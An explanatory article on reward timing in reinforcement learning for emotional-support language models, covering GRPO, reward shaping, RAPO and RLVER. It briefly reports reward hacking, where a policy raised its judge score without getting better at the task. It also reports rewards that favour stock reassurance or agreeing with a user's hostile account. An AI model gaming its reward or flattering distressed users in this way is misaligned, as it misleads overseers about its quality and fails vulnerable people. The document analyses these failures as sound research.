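# Turn-Level and Whole-Conversation Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Support

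## Rewards, turns and credit in a supportive conversation

In research on dialogue systems, emotional support means conversation that lowers a person's distress and helps them work through a problem. A language model can learn to provide it by imitating transcripts of human supporters. It can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model holds practice conversations, a program scores how they went, and training makes behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward, more likely.

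Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, requires developers to decide when to score a conversation. They can measure how the person feels right after each reply, at the end of the conversation, or in a simulated future. The timing matters because different kinds of help work at different speeds. Soothing replies, which comfort, reassure or validate, tend to bring relief at once. Exploration, which means asking about the problem or reflecting it back so that the person says more, can hurt before it helps. So can challenge, which means disagreeing, offering another reading of events, or holding a limit. A reward based only on how the person feels right after each reply may therefore teach a model to soothe when a good supporter would have asked a question.

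### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule for choosing the next reply. It practices with a simulated user, a second language model that plays someone seeking support, based on a written profile of that person's background, problem and manner. A judge, also a language model, scores the replies or the user's state. One model can serve as both simulated user and judge. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user updates two scores of its own after each reply, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship, both from 0 to 100. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles.

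In each pass through the loop, the program starts several conversations from one scenario. The policy writes a reply, the simulated user answers, and the judge records the user's state. The reply and answer make up one turn. A conversation ends when the simulated user breaks off or it reaches a maximum number of turns, and each finished conversation is one rollout. A formula then converts the recorded states into rewards, and an optimisation algorithm compares the rollouts and adjusts the policy to make the wording of the better-scoring replies more probable. The adjusted policy produces the next batch of conversations, and the process repeats for perhaps hundreds of rounds. No distressed human takes part, so any mistake that the simulated user and the judge share directly affects what the policy learns.

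### ESConv and the measurement of distress

ESConv is the best-known collection of human conversations in this field. To build it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) paired crowdworkers in text chats, as described in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. One worker described a difficulty from their own life, such as a job crisis or a breakup, and the other tried to help after taking a training course and an exam. The 2021 paper reports 1,053 dialogues, but later descriptions, such as the one in *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025), give 1,300.

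ESConv includes help-seekers' ratings both from before and after each conversation and from during it. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the chat, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. They also rated helpfulness from one to five stars after every two messages from the supporter, and these ratings averaged 4.03, 4.30 and 4.44 over the first, middle and last phases of the conversations. Supporters asked most of their questions early on, so the phase with the most exploration received the lowest ratings. This is at best weak evidence that exploration itself lowers ratings, since strategy and elapsed time change together in these data, and help-seekers may simply warm to anyone who has listened for twenty minutes.

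The fall of almost two points is not good evidence of the typical effect of peer support either, because ESConv is largely a collection of conversations that worked, or that its makers judged to have worked. Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations, dropped those that were unfinished or short, and then applied acceptance criteria, including an improvement of at least one point. In 130 conversations, the recorded ratings failed only this criterion. The team concluded that most of these help-seekers had read the scale backwards, revised 92% of the cases and kept them.

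Liu and colleagues based ESConv's categories on Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which has three stages: exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting because they considered reinterpreting someone's feelings difficult and risky for an untrained supporter. For a similar reason, they left out the skill Hill calls challenging, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs. Questions make up 20.9% of the supporters' messages and affirmation and reassurance 16.1%, but challenging has no label. This gap bears on the question of soothing, since Liu and colleagues also warn that a supporter who only comforts, without encouraging change, may fail to improve the help-seeker's emotions. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) cautions that the supporters were trained peers, not counsellors, and that ESConv is no guide to crisis work.

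### Where the reward can sit

Suppose the judge puts the user's distress on a scale from 0 to 100. Write $d_0$ for distress at the start and $d_t$ for distress after turn $t$, and let the conversation have $T$ turns. The immediate reward for a reply is the fall in distress directly after it:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

A terminal reward is one score for the state at the end of the conversation. In the simplest version, it is the total fall, $d_0 - d_T$.

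The return from turn $t$ adds up the rewards from that turn to the end, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, a point of relief adds the same amount to the return whenever it comes. At $\gamma = 0$, the return is just the reward for the current turn.

Like a return, a look-ahead reward depends on what happens after a reply, but it uses continuations generated to score that reply instead of the single one in the rollout. The program has the simulated user and a supporter model continue the conversation from a candidate reply, perhaps several times, and scores the reply by how those continuations go.

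Published systems differ in what they reward. RAPO rewards the user's next reaction, RLVER rewards the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation, and RLFF-ESC rewards the outcome of simulated continuations.

### Two invented dialogues

The small example below uses invented numbers to show how these rewards can conflict. It is not evidence of how people respond to support.

A user with a distress score of 80 writes that they dread going to work after a quarrel with their manager. In one dialogue, the policy responds with sympathy and reassurance. The user's distress falls at once, then falls a little more, and then levels off because the policy hasn't addressed the quarrel. In the other dialogue, the policy asks what the manager said. Recounting it is painful and raises the user's distress to 84, but it also reveals what the user is really afraid of, which the policy can address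 in its next two replies.

| | Soothing dialogue | Exploring dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at the start and after each turn | 80, 68, 64, 64 | 80, 84, 60, 40 |
| Immediate reward at turns 1, 2, 3 | 12, 4, 0 | −4, 24, 20 |
| Total fall | 16 | 40 |
| Return from turn 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 15.8 | 36.85 |

Immediate reward prefers the soothing first reply, 12 against −4. The terminal result prefers the exploring dialogue, 40 against 16. The return from turn 1 sides with the terminal result, since for the exploring dialogue it comes to

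$$-4 + 0.95 \times 24 + 0.95^2 \times 20 = 36.85$$

and for the soothing dialogue to $12 + 0.95 \times 4 + 0 = 15.8$.

The ranking depends on $\gamma$. The two returns are equal when $-4 + 24\gamma + 20\gamma^2 = 12 + 4\gamma$, or at a $\gamma$ of about 0.52. Below that value, the later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for the low reward on the first question. Values of $\gamma$ near 1 leave a wide margin in this case, but the margin would narrow in a longer conversation where relief came later. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward for relief that arrives ten turns later counts for about 60% of its undiscounted value.

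### From reward to update: GRPO

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses rewards to decide which replies to make more likely. Many systems in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The older method, PPO, trains another network alongside the policy, typically about as large, to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

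Let the group have $K$ members with rewards $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(K)}$. The advantage of member $i$ is

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(K)})}{\text{std}(r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(K)})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_{i,k},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,k}\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

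Here $o_i$ is the text of sample $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length, and $k$ indexes its tokens (words or pieces of words). The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability the updated policy gives a token divided by the probability it had when the sample was drawn. Clipping removes any further gain in the objective once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, so no single batch can move the policy far. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. In a support conversation, the scenario replaces the mathematics question, and the policy's replies over a whole rollout replace the answer.

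The two invented dialogues can be treated as one group. If the reward is the total fall, they score 40 and 16, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12, so the exploring dialogue has an advantage of +1 and the soothing dialogue −1. If the reward is instead the immediate change after the first reply, the same dialogues score −4 and 12, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8. The advantages therefore swap signs, and training pushes the policy away from the question and towards the reassurance.

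The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an advantage measures a sample's value only relative to other samples from the same prompt, and that dividing by the standard deviation introduces biases. Two rollouts with total falls of 40 and 39 would also get advantages of +1 and −1, even though their totals are nearly equal. Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it.

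### Scoring each turn and crediting each turn

It would be easy to conclude that scoring every turn makes a model short-sighted and that scoring only the end makes it patient. The arithmetic does not support this. Without discounting, the immediate rewards add up to

$$(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots + (d_{T-1} - d_T) = d_0 - d_T$$

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the exploring dialogue, −4 + 24 + 20 = 40. A policy that maximises the sum of all the per-turn changes pursues exactly the same goal as one that maximises the total fall. Short-sightedness enters at a later step, when the algorithm credits a reply with its own change and nothing after it.

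DeepSeekMath already contains the alternative. Besides the version with one score per answer, it describes a version in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. The algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together and then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Applied to the invented dialogues, the six immediate rewards have a mean of about 9.33 and a standard deviation of about 10.24. The exploring first reply, with its −4, has a normalised score of −1.30, the lowest of all six. Its advantage, once the two later steps are in the sum, is +1.17. The soothing first reply goes from +0.26 to −1.17. Every turn still has its own score, and the question about the manager nonetheless becomes more likely. (The version has a quirk where conversations differ in length: each extra turn subtracts the group mean once more, so of two conversations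 with the same total fall, the longer one scores lower whenever that mean is positive.)

Discounting changes the goal as well as the weights. Rearranging the return from the first turn gives

$$R_1 = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,i-1} d_i - \gamma^{\,T-1} d_T$$

so a discounted return is a score for the final state plus a charge for distress along the way. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the exploring dialogue pays 7.05 points for its two intermediate states and the soothing dialogue 6.44, which is next to no difference. As $\gamma$ falls, the charge on the earliest states grows until it is all that remains. One can defend a small charge of this kind, since it is a real cost to a person to spend twenty minutes more upset than necessary. But it is a judgement about what good support consists of, and a developer makes it, knowingly or not, by setting $\gamma$.

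### Potential-based reward shaping

Rewarding changes in distress resembles reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Careless extra rewards can ruin the result. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A support model would face the same loophole if its developer rewarded every fall in distress and ignored every rise. The model would then earn ten points each time a user's distress fell from 80 to 70, even if it kept returning to 80.

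The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding an extra reward of this form to the original reward does not change the best policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. Wiewiora (2003) explains the intuition in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A cycle through a sequence of states produces no net benefit, because the learner loses any extra reward it gained by the time it returns to its starting state.

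Conversations end, and for tasks that end the guarantee needs one further condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the sum for an episode of $N$ steps. If $U$ is the original return, the return with shaping is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is harmless because no action can affect it. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on what the learner did, so it can change which policy is best. In an example from Grześ, one end state gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, a learner trained with the shaped reward chooses the state that gives 0. The potential must therefore be zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because it has reached its maximum length.

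If the potential is minus the distress and $\gamma = 1$, $F$ becomes $d_{t-1} - d_t$, the immediate reward in the invented example. The theorem's guarantee does not carry over, however, because it protects an original reward from distortion by an extra one, and the two dialogues have no reward other than the change in distress. If one enforces Grześ's condition by setting the final potential to zero, the rewards become −4, 24 and 60 in the exploring dialogue and 12, 4 and 64 in the soothing one. Both add up to 80, so the total reward no longer favours either dialogue. The condition has removed the final distress, which is what such training aims to reduce. The theorem would apply in full if a developer had a separate measure of a good outcome and added changes in distress only as guidance, with the final potential set to zero.

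The theorem also does not help a learner that credits each reply only with the immediate change in distress. Such a learner in effect has $\gamma = 0$, which reduces the shaping formula to $-\Phi(s)$, a score for the state before the reply that the reply cannot influence. The immediate fall in distress is therefore a goal in its own right rather than a shaping reward.

According to Klassen's slides, learning becomes easy when the potential equals the best return obtainable from each state. Distress is therefore a good potential to the extent that how a person feels now predicts how far they can still get. In the invented example, distress predicts this badly because it ranks the user at 68 ahead of the user at 84.

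### One score for every reply

Terminal reward avoids the bias towards quick relief, but it makes it hard to assign credit to individual replies. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Zhu and colleagues point out that a rollout of emotional dialogue can contain both helpful and harmful replies, and a single final score does not show which are which.

In the exploring dialogue, distress is down to 60 after the second turn. If the policy then made a dismissive remark that raised it to 66, followed by a good reply that lowered it to 40, the total fall would still be 40 points. The dismissive remark and the question that opened up the problem would both still get an advantage of +1 relative to the soothing dialogue. In the soothing dialogue, the warm first reply lowered distress by 12 points but is penalized along with the two replies that achieved little.

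This error is milder than the one immediate reward makes, because more rollouts can correct it. Dismissive remarks should appear more often in conversations that end badly, so over many rollouts their average advantage falls and the policy stops producing them. But generating that many rollouts takes a lot of computation. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per question in its mathematics experiments, and each was a single answer, whereas a support rollout needs a call to the simulated user, and often to a judge, at every turn. With immediate reward alone, more rollouts do not help, because 12 remains larger than −4 regardless of how many are run.

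Using returns only partly fixes this problem. From the dismissive remark onwards, the return at $\gamma = 0.95$ is $-6 + 0.95 \times 26 = 18.7$, which is positive only because of the next reply. This one rollout can't show whether the −6 was a setback that the policy had to mend or, like the −4 at the first turn, a drop that made the later gain possible. Finding out requires trying other replies from the same point and comparing the results. GRPO does that for the first reply, where all the rollouts in a group share one starting point. By the second turn, one user is at 68 and another at 84, and they have said different things. An exact comparison would mean branching every conversation at every turn, and Zhang and colleagues note that the computation this takes grows exponentially with conversation length. With four alternative replies at each of eight turns, one scenario would require 65,536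 conversations.

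## Rewarding the user's next reaction: RAPO

Branching a conversation at every turn and following each branch to the end takes too much computation. Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), from *Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), follows each branch for only one more message, which takes little. The policy writes several replies to the same message, a simulated user reacts once to each, and a judge compares the results. Nothing after that reaction can affect the score, so RAPO's reward is almost purely immediate.

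The idea has a precedent in dialogue systems that carry out tasks for a user. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a reward that compares the simulated user's next emotion across alternative replies to the same context. That system also had a discount factor $\gamma$ over turns, so a reply could earn credit for what came later. RAPO has no discount factor, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0.

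### From a recorded dialogue to four reactions

Training starts from the human conversations in ESConv. A language model reads the finished dialogues and selects the supporter turns worth training on, which reduces about 13,000 turns to 5,412. Ye and colleagues call this step hindsight dialogue selection. For each selected turn, the policy gets the human conversation up to that point and writes four replies. ESC-Role, a model fine-tuned to play people in distress, then answers each reply as the user. The reward does not use the human supporter's original reply.

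The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It reads the history, the four replies and the four reactions, and gives each reply a written critique, a rank and a score between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues call it a generative reward model because it produces text as well as numbers. *Echo-N1* (2025) offers some support for this choice. In its experiments, training for empathy stayed stable with a generative reward model, while one that produced only a score led to severe reward hacking, where the policy learned to raise its score without getting better at the task.

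Because the four replies share one history, GRPO can compare them fairly at any point in a conversation, not only at the first turn. Three passes through 5,412 histories with four replies each require about 65,000 simulated reactions, roughly the number of conversations that full branching would need for a single eight-turn scenario. But the policy never continues a conversation after the simulated reaction, so RAPO cannot detect whether a painful question would make a good reply possible two turns later.

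The name "hindsight" overstates how much the method uses the outcome of a conversation. Only the selecting model sees a whole dialogue, so only the selection step can take into account how the conversation turned out. Ye and colleagues instruct that model to keep turns whose replies show empathy, coping strategies, reframing or useful clarifying questions, and to drop greetings, small talk and bare acknowledgements. They do not instruct it to check whether the person felt better later. Selection also determines only which moments the policy is trained on, not which of the four replies scores best.

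### Combining scores with critiques

One of RAPO's rules worsens GRPO's tendency to turn small differences in score into large differences in advantage. The judge must give every reply a different score, even when it detects no difference in quality. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34).

The critiques enter through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, receives the original reply, the user's reaction, the critique and the best of the four replies, with an instruction to write an improved version. Training then moves the policy, which sees only the history, towards the teacher's probabilities. Ye and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to adding a term to each token's advantage:

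$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \hat{A}^{(i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi(o_{i,k}\mid x, f_i, o_{i,<k})}{\pi(o_{i,k}\mid x, o_{i,<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the dialogue history, $f_i$ is the feedback on reply $i$, $o_{i,k}$ is the reply's $k$-th token, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the critique makes the teacher less likely to use a judgmental phrase, the tokens of that phrase get a negative term even when the reply as a whole scored well. This assigns credit more finely within a reply but doesn't account for later turns, since the critique and the score are both based only on the user's next reaction.

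The added term is also small. Ye and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001, so a token that the teacher finds ten times as probable as the policy does gains about 0.0023, next to reply-level advantages of around 1. (This is only a rough guide, because the distillation they ran compares the 256 most probable tokens at each position.)

### Stock sympathy and the simulated user

Ye and colleagues designed RAPO as an alternative to rubrics, which are fixed lists of criteria that a judge applies to every reply. They object that a rubric cannot cover each person's particular needs, so a sympathetic sentence that would fit anyone can score well. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people whose presentations have gone badly. One is a perfectionist, and the other is resilient but frustrated at getting no useful criticism. If a supporter tells them both not to be too hard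 on themselves, the perfectionist may feel that the supporter is belittling their sense of responsibility, while the other may feel encouraged. A judge who looks only for empathy would score the sentence highly in both conversations.

A simulated reaction could reveal the difference, because the perfectionist would get irritated and the judge would see it. Ye and colleagues add that judges interpret abstract rubrics inconsistently, giving scores that cluster together or change with the prompt's wording. They accept that any one simulated reaction may be unreliable, but argue that comparing four reactions to the same context counteracts the noise.

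Comparing the four reactions helps against random noise, but it can't remove a bias they all share. If ESC-Role responds more favorably to reassurance than people do, reassurance will tend to win in every group. The simulated user's instructions give some reason for concern. In a few lines, they tell it to talk naturally, reveal its worries gradually and treat its own reaction as the sign of whether the support was effective. That last instruction assumes that effective support feels good immediately, which is in dispute.

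The published instructions also contain no user profile, so ESC-Role has to infer the person's character from the conversation so far. If the person is a perfectionist but has not shown it yet, ESC-Role will simulate the same reaction it would for anyone else. This weakens the case that reactions make the reward personal. In the EmoHarbor experiments, human judges found that in 64% of pairs, dialogues from simulated users with full profiles were more lifelike than dialogues from users with only basic details.

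A simulated user can also be hard to please. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) includes a case in which a policy trained with RLVER, a method that rewards the simulated user's final emotional state, endorsed the user's hostile account of a conflict. The user's emotion score fell to 10. The paper's own policy recognised the effort the user had put into creative work and offered another reading of the conflict, which brought the score to 98. Although this single case was chosen to display the second policy's strengths, it shows that a simulated user's score can fall after agreement and rise after mild challenge. The behaviour a policy learns from a reaction-based reward therefore depends heavily on the simulated user. Ye and colleagues used only ESC-Role for emotional support and acknowledge that, because of the training cost,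 they did not test how much this choice matters.

RAPO still gives its judge scoring criteria and a list of faults that must lower the score significantly. The first fault listed is formulaic or generic empathy, so if training did reduce stock sympathy, this explicit penalty might be the reason. Another is escalating or reinforcing the user's negative emotions. In the invented dialogues, the question about the manager raised distress from 80 to 84, which a judge could well count as escalation. But the judge, DeepSeek-R1, bases its score on the user's words rather than on the difference between two distress scores, so it could also count a painful, fuller answer as progress. RAPO is therefore less certain to favour soothing than a reward equal to the fall in distress.

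### Results on EmoHarbor

EmoHarbor tests whole conversations, so it can show whether training on single replies also improves them. Each of its 100 simulated users has a detailed profile. After each reply, one model writes the user's private thoughts and another writes what the user says aloud. A third rates the finished conversation from the user's point of view, scoring ten dimensions from 1 to 5. Conversations last up to 15 turns, but users can leave earlier.

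Ye and colleagues trained three small open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, with RAPO and two baseline methods. In the GRPO baseline, a judge scores each reply against a rubric. In Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), the judge also uses a rubric but compares the replies in a group with one another. Neither baseline includes a user reaction or scores a whole conversation, so the experiment compares ways of judging one reply and does not show how turn-level reward compares with terminal reward.

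| EmoHarbor score (1–5) | Untrained | GRPO | CPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, overall | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mood improvement | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Qwen-3-8B, overall | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Qwen-3-8B, mood improvement | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, overall | 2.99 | 2.59 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, mood improvement | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.03 | 2.05 |

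RAPO has the highest overall score for every model, but the gains over no training are only 0.17, 0.08 and 0.05. Mood scores rise by 0.05, 0.11 and 0.05. Over 100 users, a rise of 0.05 equals one extra point for five of them. The mood scores are also low in absolute terms. On this scale, 1 means that the user's mood worsened significantly, 2 that the conversation had no positive effect, and 3 that it went smoothly without improving the user's mood. After RAPO training, Qwen-2.5-7B still tends to leave these users feeling worse. It rarely provides quick relief, so RAPO does not seem to have taught it to do so. Larger models do far better without this training. In the EmoHarbor results, Google's Gemini-3-Pro scores 4.44 overall and 4.06 for mood.

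The untrained scores are uncertain. Ye and colleagues had earlier published EmoHarbor scores for untrained Qwen-2.5-7B that match those in the RAPO paper to two decimal places on eight of ten dimensions. The two that differ are problem resolution (1.78 in the earlier paper, 1.69 in the RAPO paper) and mood improvement (1.27 and 1.21). For Llama-3-8B, only problem resolution differs (2.40 and 2.03). Compared with the earlier scores, RAPO training improves neither Qwen's mood score, which is 1.26 after training, nor Llama's overall score, which is 3.04 both before and after.

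The test may also favor RAPO in other ways. Four of RAPO's five authors also built EmoHarbor, and their instructions for the training judge closely follow those for EmoHarbor's rater, including the warning not to be lenient, cooperative or neutral. This gives a policy trained to satisfy the judge an advantage when the rater scores it. The ratings also agree only moderately with human opinion. When 50 people talked with five chatbots and rated 183 conversations, the best correlation between a model's mood ratings and theirs was 0.61.

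Most of RAPO's improvement over the GRPO baseline already appears with CPO, in which the judge compares replies. For Llama-3-8B, mood rises from 1.56 with GRPO to 2.03 with CPO and 2.05 with RAPO. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rises by 0.21 from GRPO to CPO and by another 0.01 from CPO to RAPO.

### Taking the user's reactions away

Ye and colleagues also ran three ablations on Qwen-2.5-7B, each removing or replacing part of RAPO. One replaces the user's reactions with a rubric reward, one drops the distillation of critiques, and one does both, which leaves CPO. Together with the full system, they allow rubric and reaction rewards to be compared with and without critiques.

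| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rubric reward | Reaction reward |
|---|---|---|
| EmoHarbor overall, no distillation | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| EmoHarbor overall, with distillation | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| Mood improvement, no distillation | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Mood improvement, with distillation | 1.28 | 1.26 |

User reactions raise the overall score slightly but do not improve mood, where one would most expect a gain. The scores for individual dimensions do not support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that reactions are crucial for capturing users' personal needs, which they draw from the lower overall score without reactions. With distillation in place, almost the entire difference comes from human-likeness (2.46 to 2.90) and safety (4.01 to 4.42). The score for how well replies suited the user rose by 0.02, adaptation of strategy fell by 0.01, and engagement stayed the same. RAPO seems to have made replies sound more natural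 and respectful without teaching the model much about the individual user.

Reactions had a clearer effect in one test outside emotional support. Sotopia is a benchmark of role-played social situations, such as negotiations, in which each character has a goal. When the trained model played both characters, removing the reactions lowered goal completion from 8.41 to 8.17 out of 10. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the other character, the score fell only from 8.22 to 8.18.

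Ye and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning without hindsight dialogue selection. They did test selection with imitation training. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 1.72 overall after learning from the selected turns and 1.58 after learning from all turns, both well below the 2.10 it scored with no training.

### Questions, advice and disagreement

If rewarding the next reaction taught a policy to soothe, its replies should contain fewer questions, less advice or less disagreement. The closest measure of this is the "suggestion" score in ESC-Eval, a benchmark in which ESC-Role again plays the user and a fine-tuned judge gives scores from 0 to 4. Switching from rubric to reaction reward lowers Qwen-2.5-7B's suggestion score from 2.54 to 2.28 with distillation, but raises it from 2.41 to 2.69 without distillation. Reaction reward has no consistent effect on advice, at least as this judge rates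 it. The benchmark's empathy score is at or near 3.00 for all the trained versions, so it doesn't distinguish between the two rewards.

Three master's students compared pairs of replies in 50 dialogues, but they judged only overall preference, so their votes also do not show whether the preferred replies asked more, advised more or comforted more. They preferred full RAPO in 46% of cases (23) and the version without user reactions in 32% (16), with the rest tied. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in three.

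Ye and colleagues require the policy to begin each reply with a strategy label from a list that includes inquiry, soothing, validation and advice-giving. Counting these labels before and after training would be an easy and more direct test of whether comfort had displaced questions, but their tables contain no such counts. Challenges to the user would be harder to detect this way because the list has no strategy for them. They also instruct the policy not to judge or invalidate the user's emotions, so it had little encouragement to disagree even before it received any reward.

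## Rewarding the emotional state at the end: RLVER and hindsight regeneration

RAPO scores each reply only by the user's next message. *RLVER* (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the conversation run to its end and uses the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward for everything the policy said. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its score on the paper's main test from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. RAPO's gains with the same model were much smaller. But both RLVER's result and the difference between its terminal reward and an immediate one depend heavily on how the simulated user works.

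### The simulated user's running score

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise for something they did. DeepSeek-V3 plays the part. After every reply it works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then gives a change $c_t$ between −10 and +10, which updates the emotion score:

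$$e_t = e_{t-1} + c_t$$

The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A second prompt is used to generate the user's next message in a mood that matches the score. For example, the instructions specify relatively negative feedback for scores between 10 and 40.

The conversation stops when the score reaches 0 or 100 (at 100, the user says thank you and goodbye), or at a turn limit, which Wang and colleagues give as 10 in one place and 8 in another. The reward is $e_T/100$. They also write that intermediate optimisation steps use $e_t$ as a per-turn reward, which conflicts with their account of the experiments, where the final score is the reward for the entire dialogue.

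Each change in the score is a response to the latest reply, and the simulated user never judges whether the whole conversation helped. Apart from the limits at 0 and 100, the final score is therefore the starting score plus the sum of these immediate reactions, like the total fall in distress in the invented dialogues. A painful question is rewarded only if later replies get better reactions than they would have without it.

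The score also differs somewhat from a measure of distress, because the instructions define it as a mixture of participation and emotion that shows whether the character enjoys the current conversation. A user could reach 100 while staying just as worried about their job.

### What the simulated users want

The 500 training scenarios use eight hidden intentions. In exactly half, the user wants to be listened to, empathised with, praised, or told that they were not at fault. In the rest, the user wants advice, critical analysis, help with self-reflection, or an explanation of why other people acted as they did. The background story specifies in advance which kinds of reply raise or lower the score.

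This mix largely determines how much reward the policy gets for soothing. In 66 scenarios, the policy does best by agreeing that the user did nothing wrong. In 132, the user wants guided self-reflection or critical analysis, and these users are the most likely to reward being challenged. The policy does not know which kind of user it has, and the user is allowed to hint at the hidden intention but not to reveal it.

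To check SAGE's reactions, four annotators judged whether a reply should raise or lower the user's score in 100 dialogue contexts. They agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time on average and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is evidence that single changes in the score go in the direction onlookers expect, but it is little evidence of how a person who wanted help would feel at the end. The SAGE paper also reports a correlation of 0.82 with an established questionnaire on the quality of helping relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire from the inner thoughts of characters it had played itself, so the correlation is weak evidence about people.

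Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o in that role, the average score of the chatbots they tested rose from 46.5 to 64.8, although the rankings stayed similar. In spot checks, they found that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to comfort without any analysis of causes. Training a policy with GPT-4o as the user would probably have encouraged more soothing, even with the same terminal reward.

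### How a value function spreads the final score

Wang and colleagues trained some models with GRPO and others with PPO. Unlike GRPO, PPO can divide the credit for a final score unevenly among the replies, because its value function, an extra network, predicts that score from the conversation so far.

Let $V_t$ be the prediction after turn $t$, with $V_0$ the prediction before the first reply and $V_T$ the actual final reward. With no discounting, a reply's credit can be the change in the prediction:

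$$\delta_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

These credits add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, so the value function redistributes the result without changing the total. Suppose it has learned that people who open up about a quarrel usually end up calmer. In the invented dialogues, its predictions of the total fall in distress might look like this:

| | Soothing dialogue | Exploring dialogue |
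|---|---|---|
| Predicted total fall at the start and after each turn | 28, 18, 16, 16 | 28, 34, 38, 40 |
| Credit from the change in prediction | −10, −2, 0 | 6, 4, 2 |
| GRPO advantage | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The question about the manager earns 6 points even though it raised distress from 80 to 84. If the policy made a dismissive remark after the second turn and then repaired the damage, the prediction might drop from 38 to 30 and then rise to 40. The remark would get −8 and the repair +10, whereas GRPO would give both +1.

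In practice, PPO usually blends a reply's own change in prediction with later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the reply's own change counts. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before the reply. The dismissive remark would then get 40 − 38 = +2, so training would still encourage it slightly. (Language models apply this formula to each token, not each turn, but the principle is the same.)

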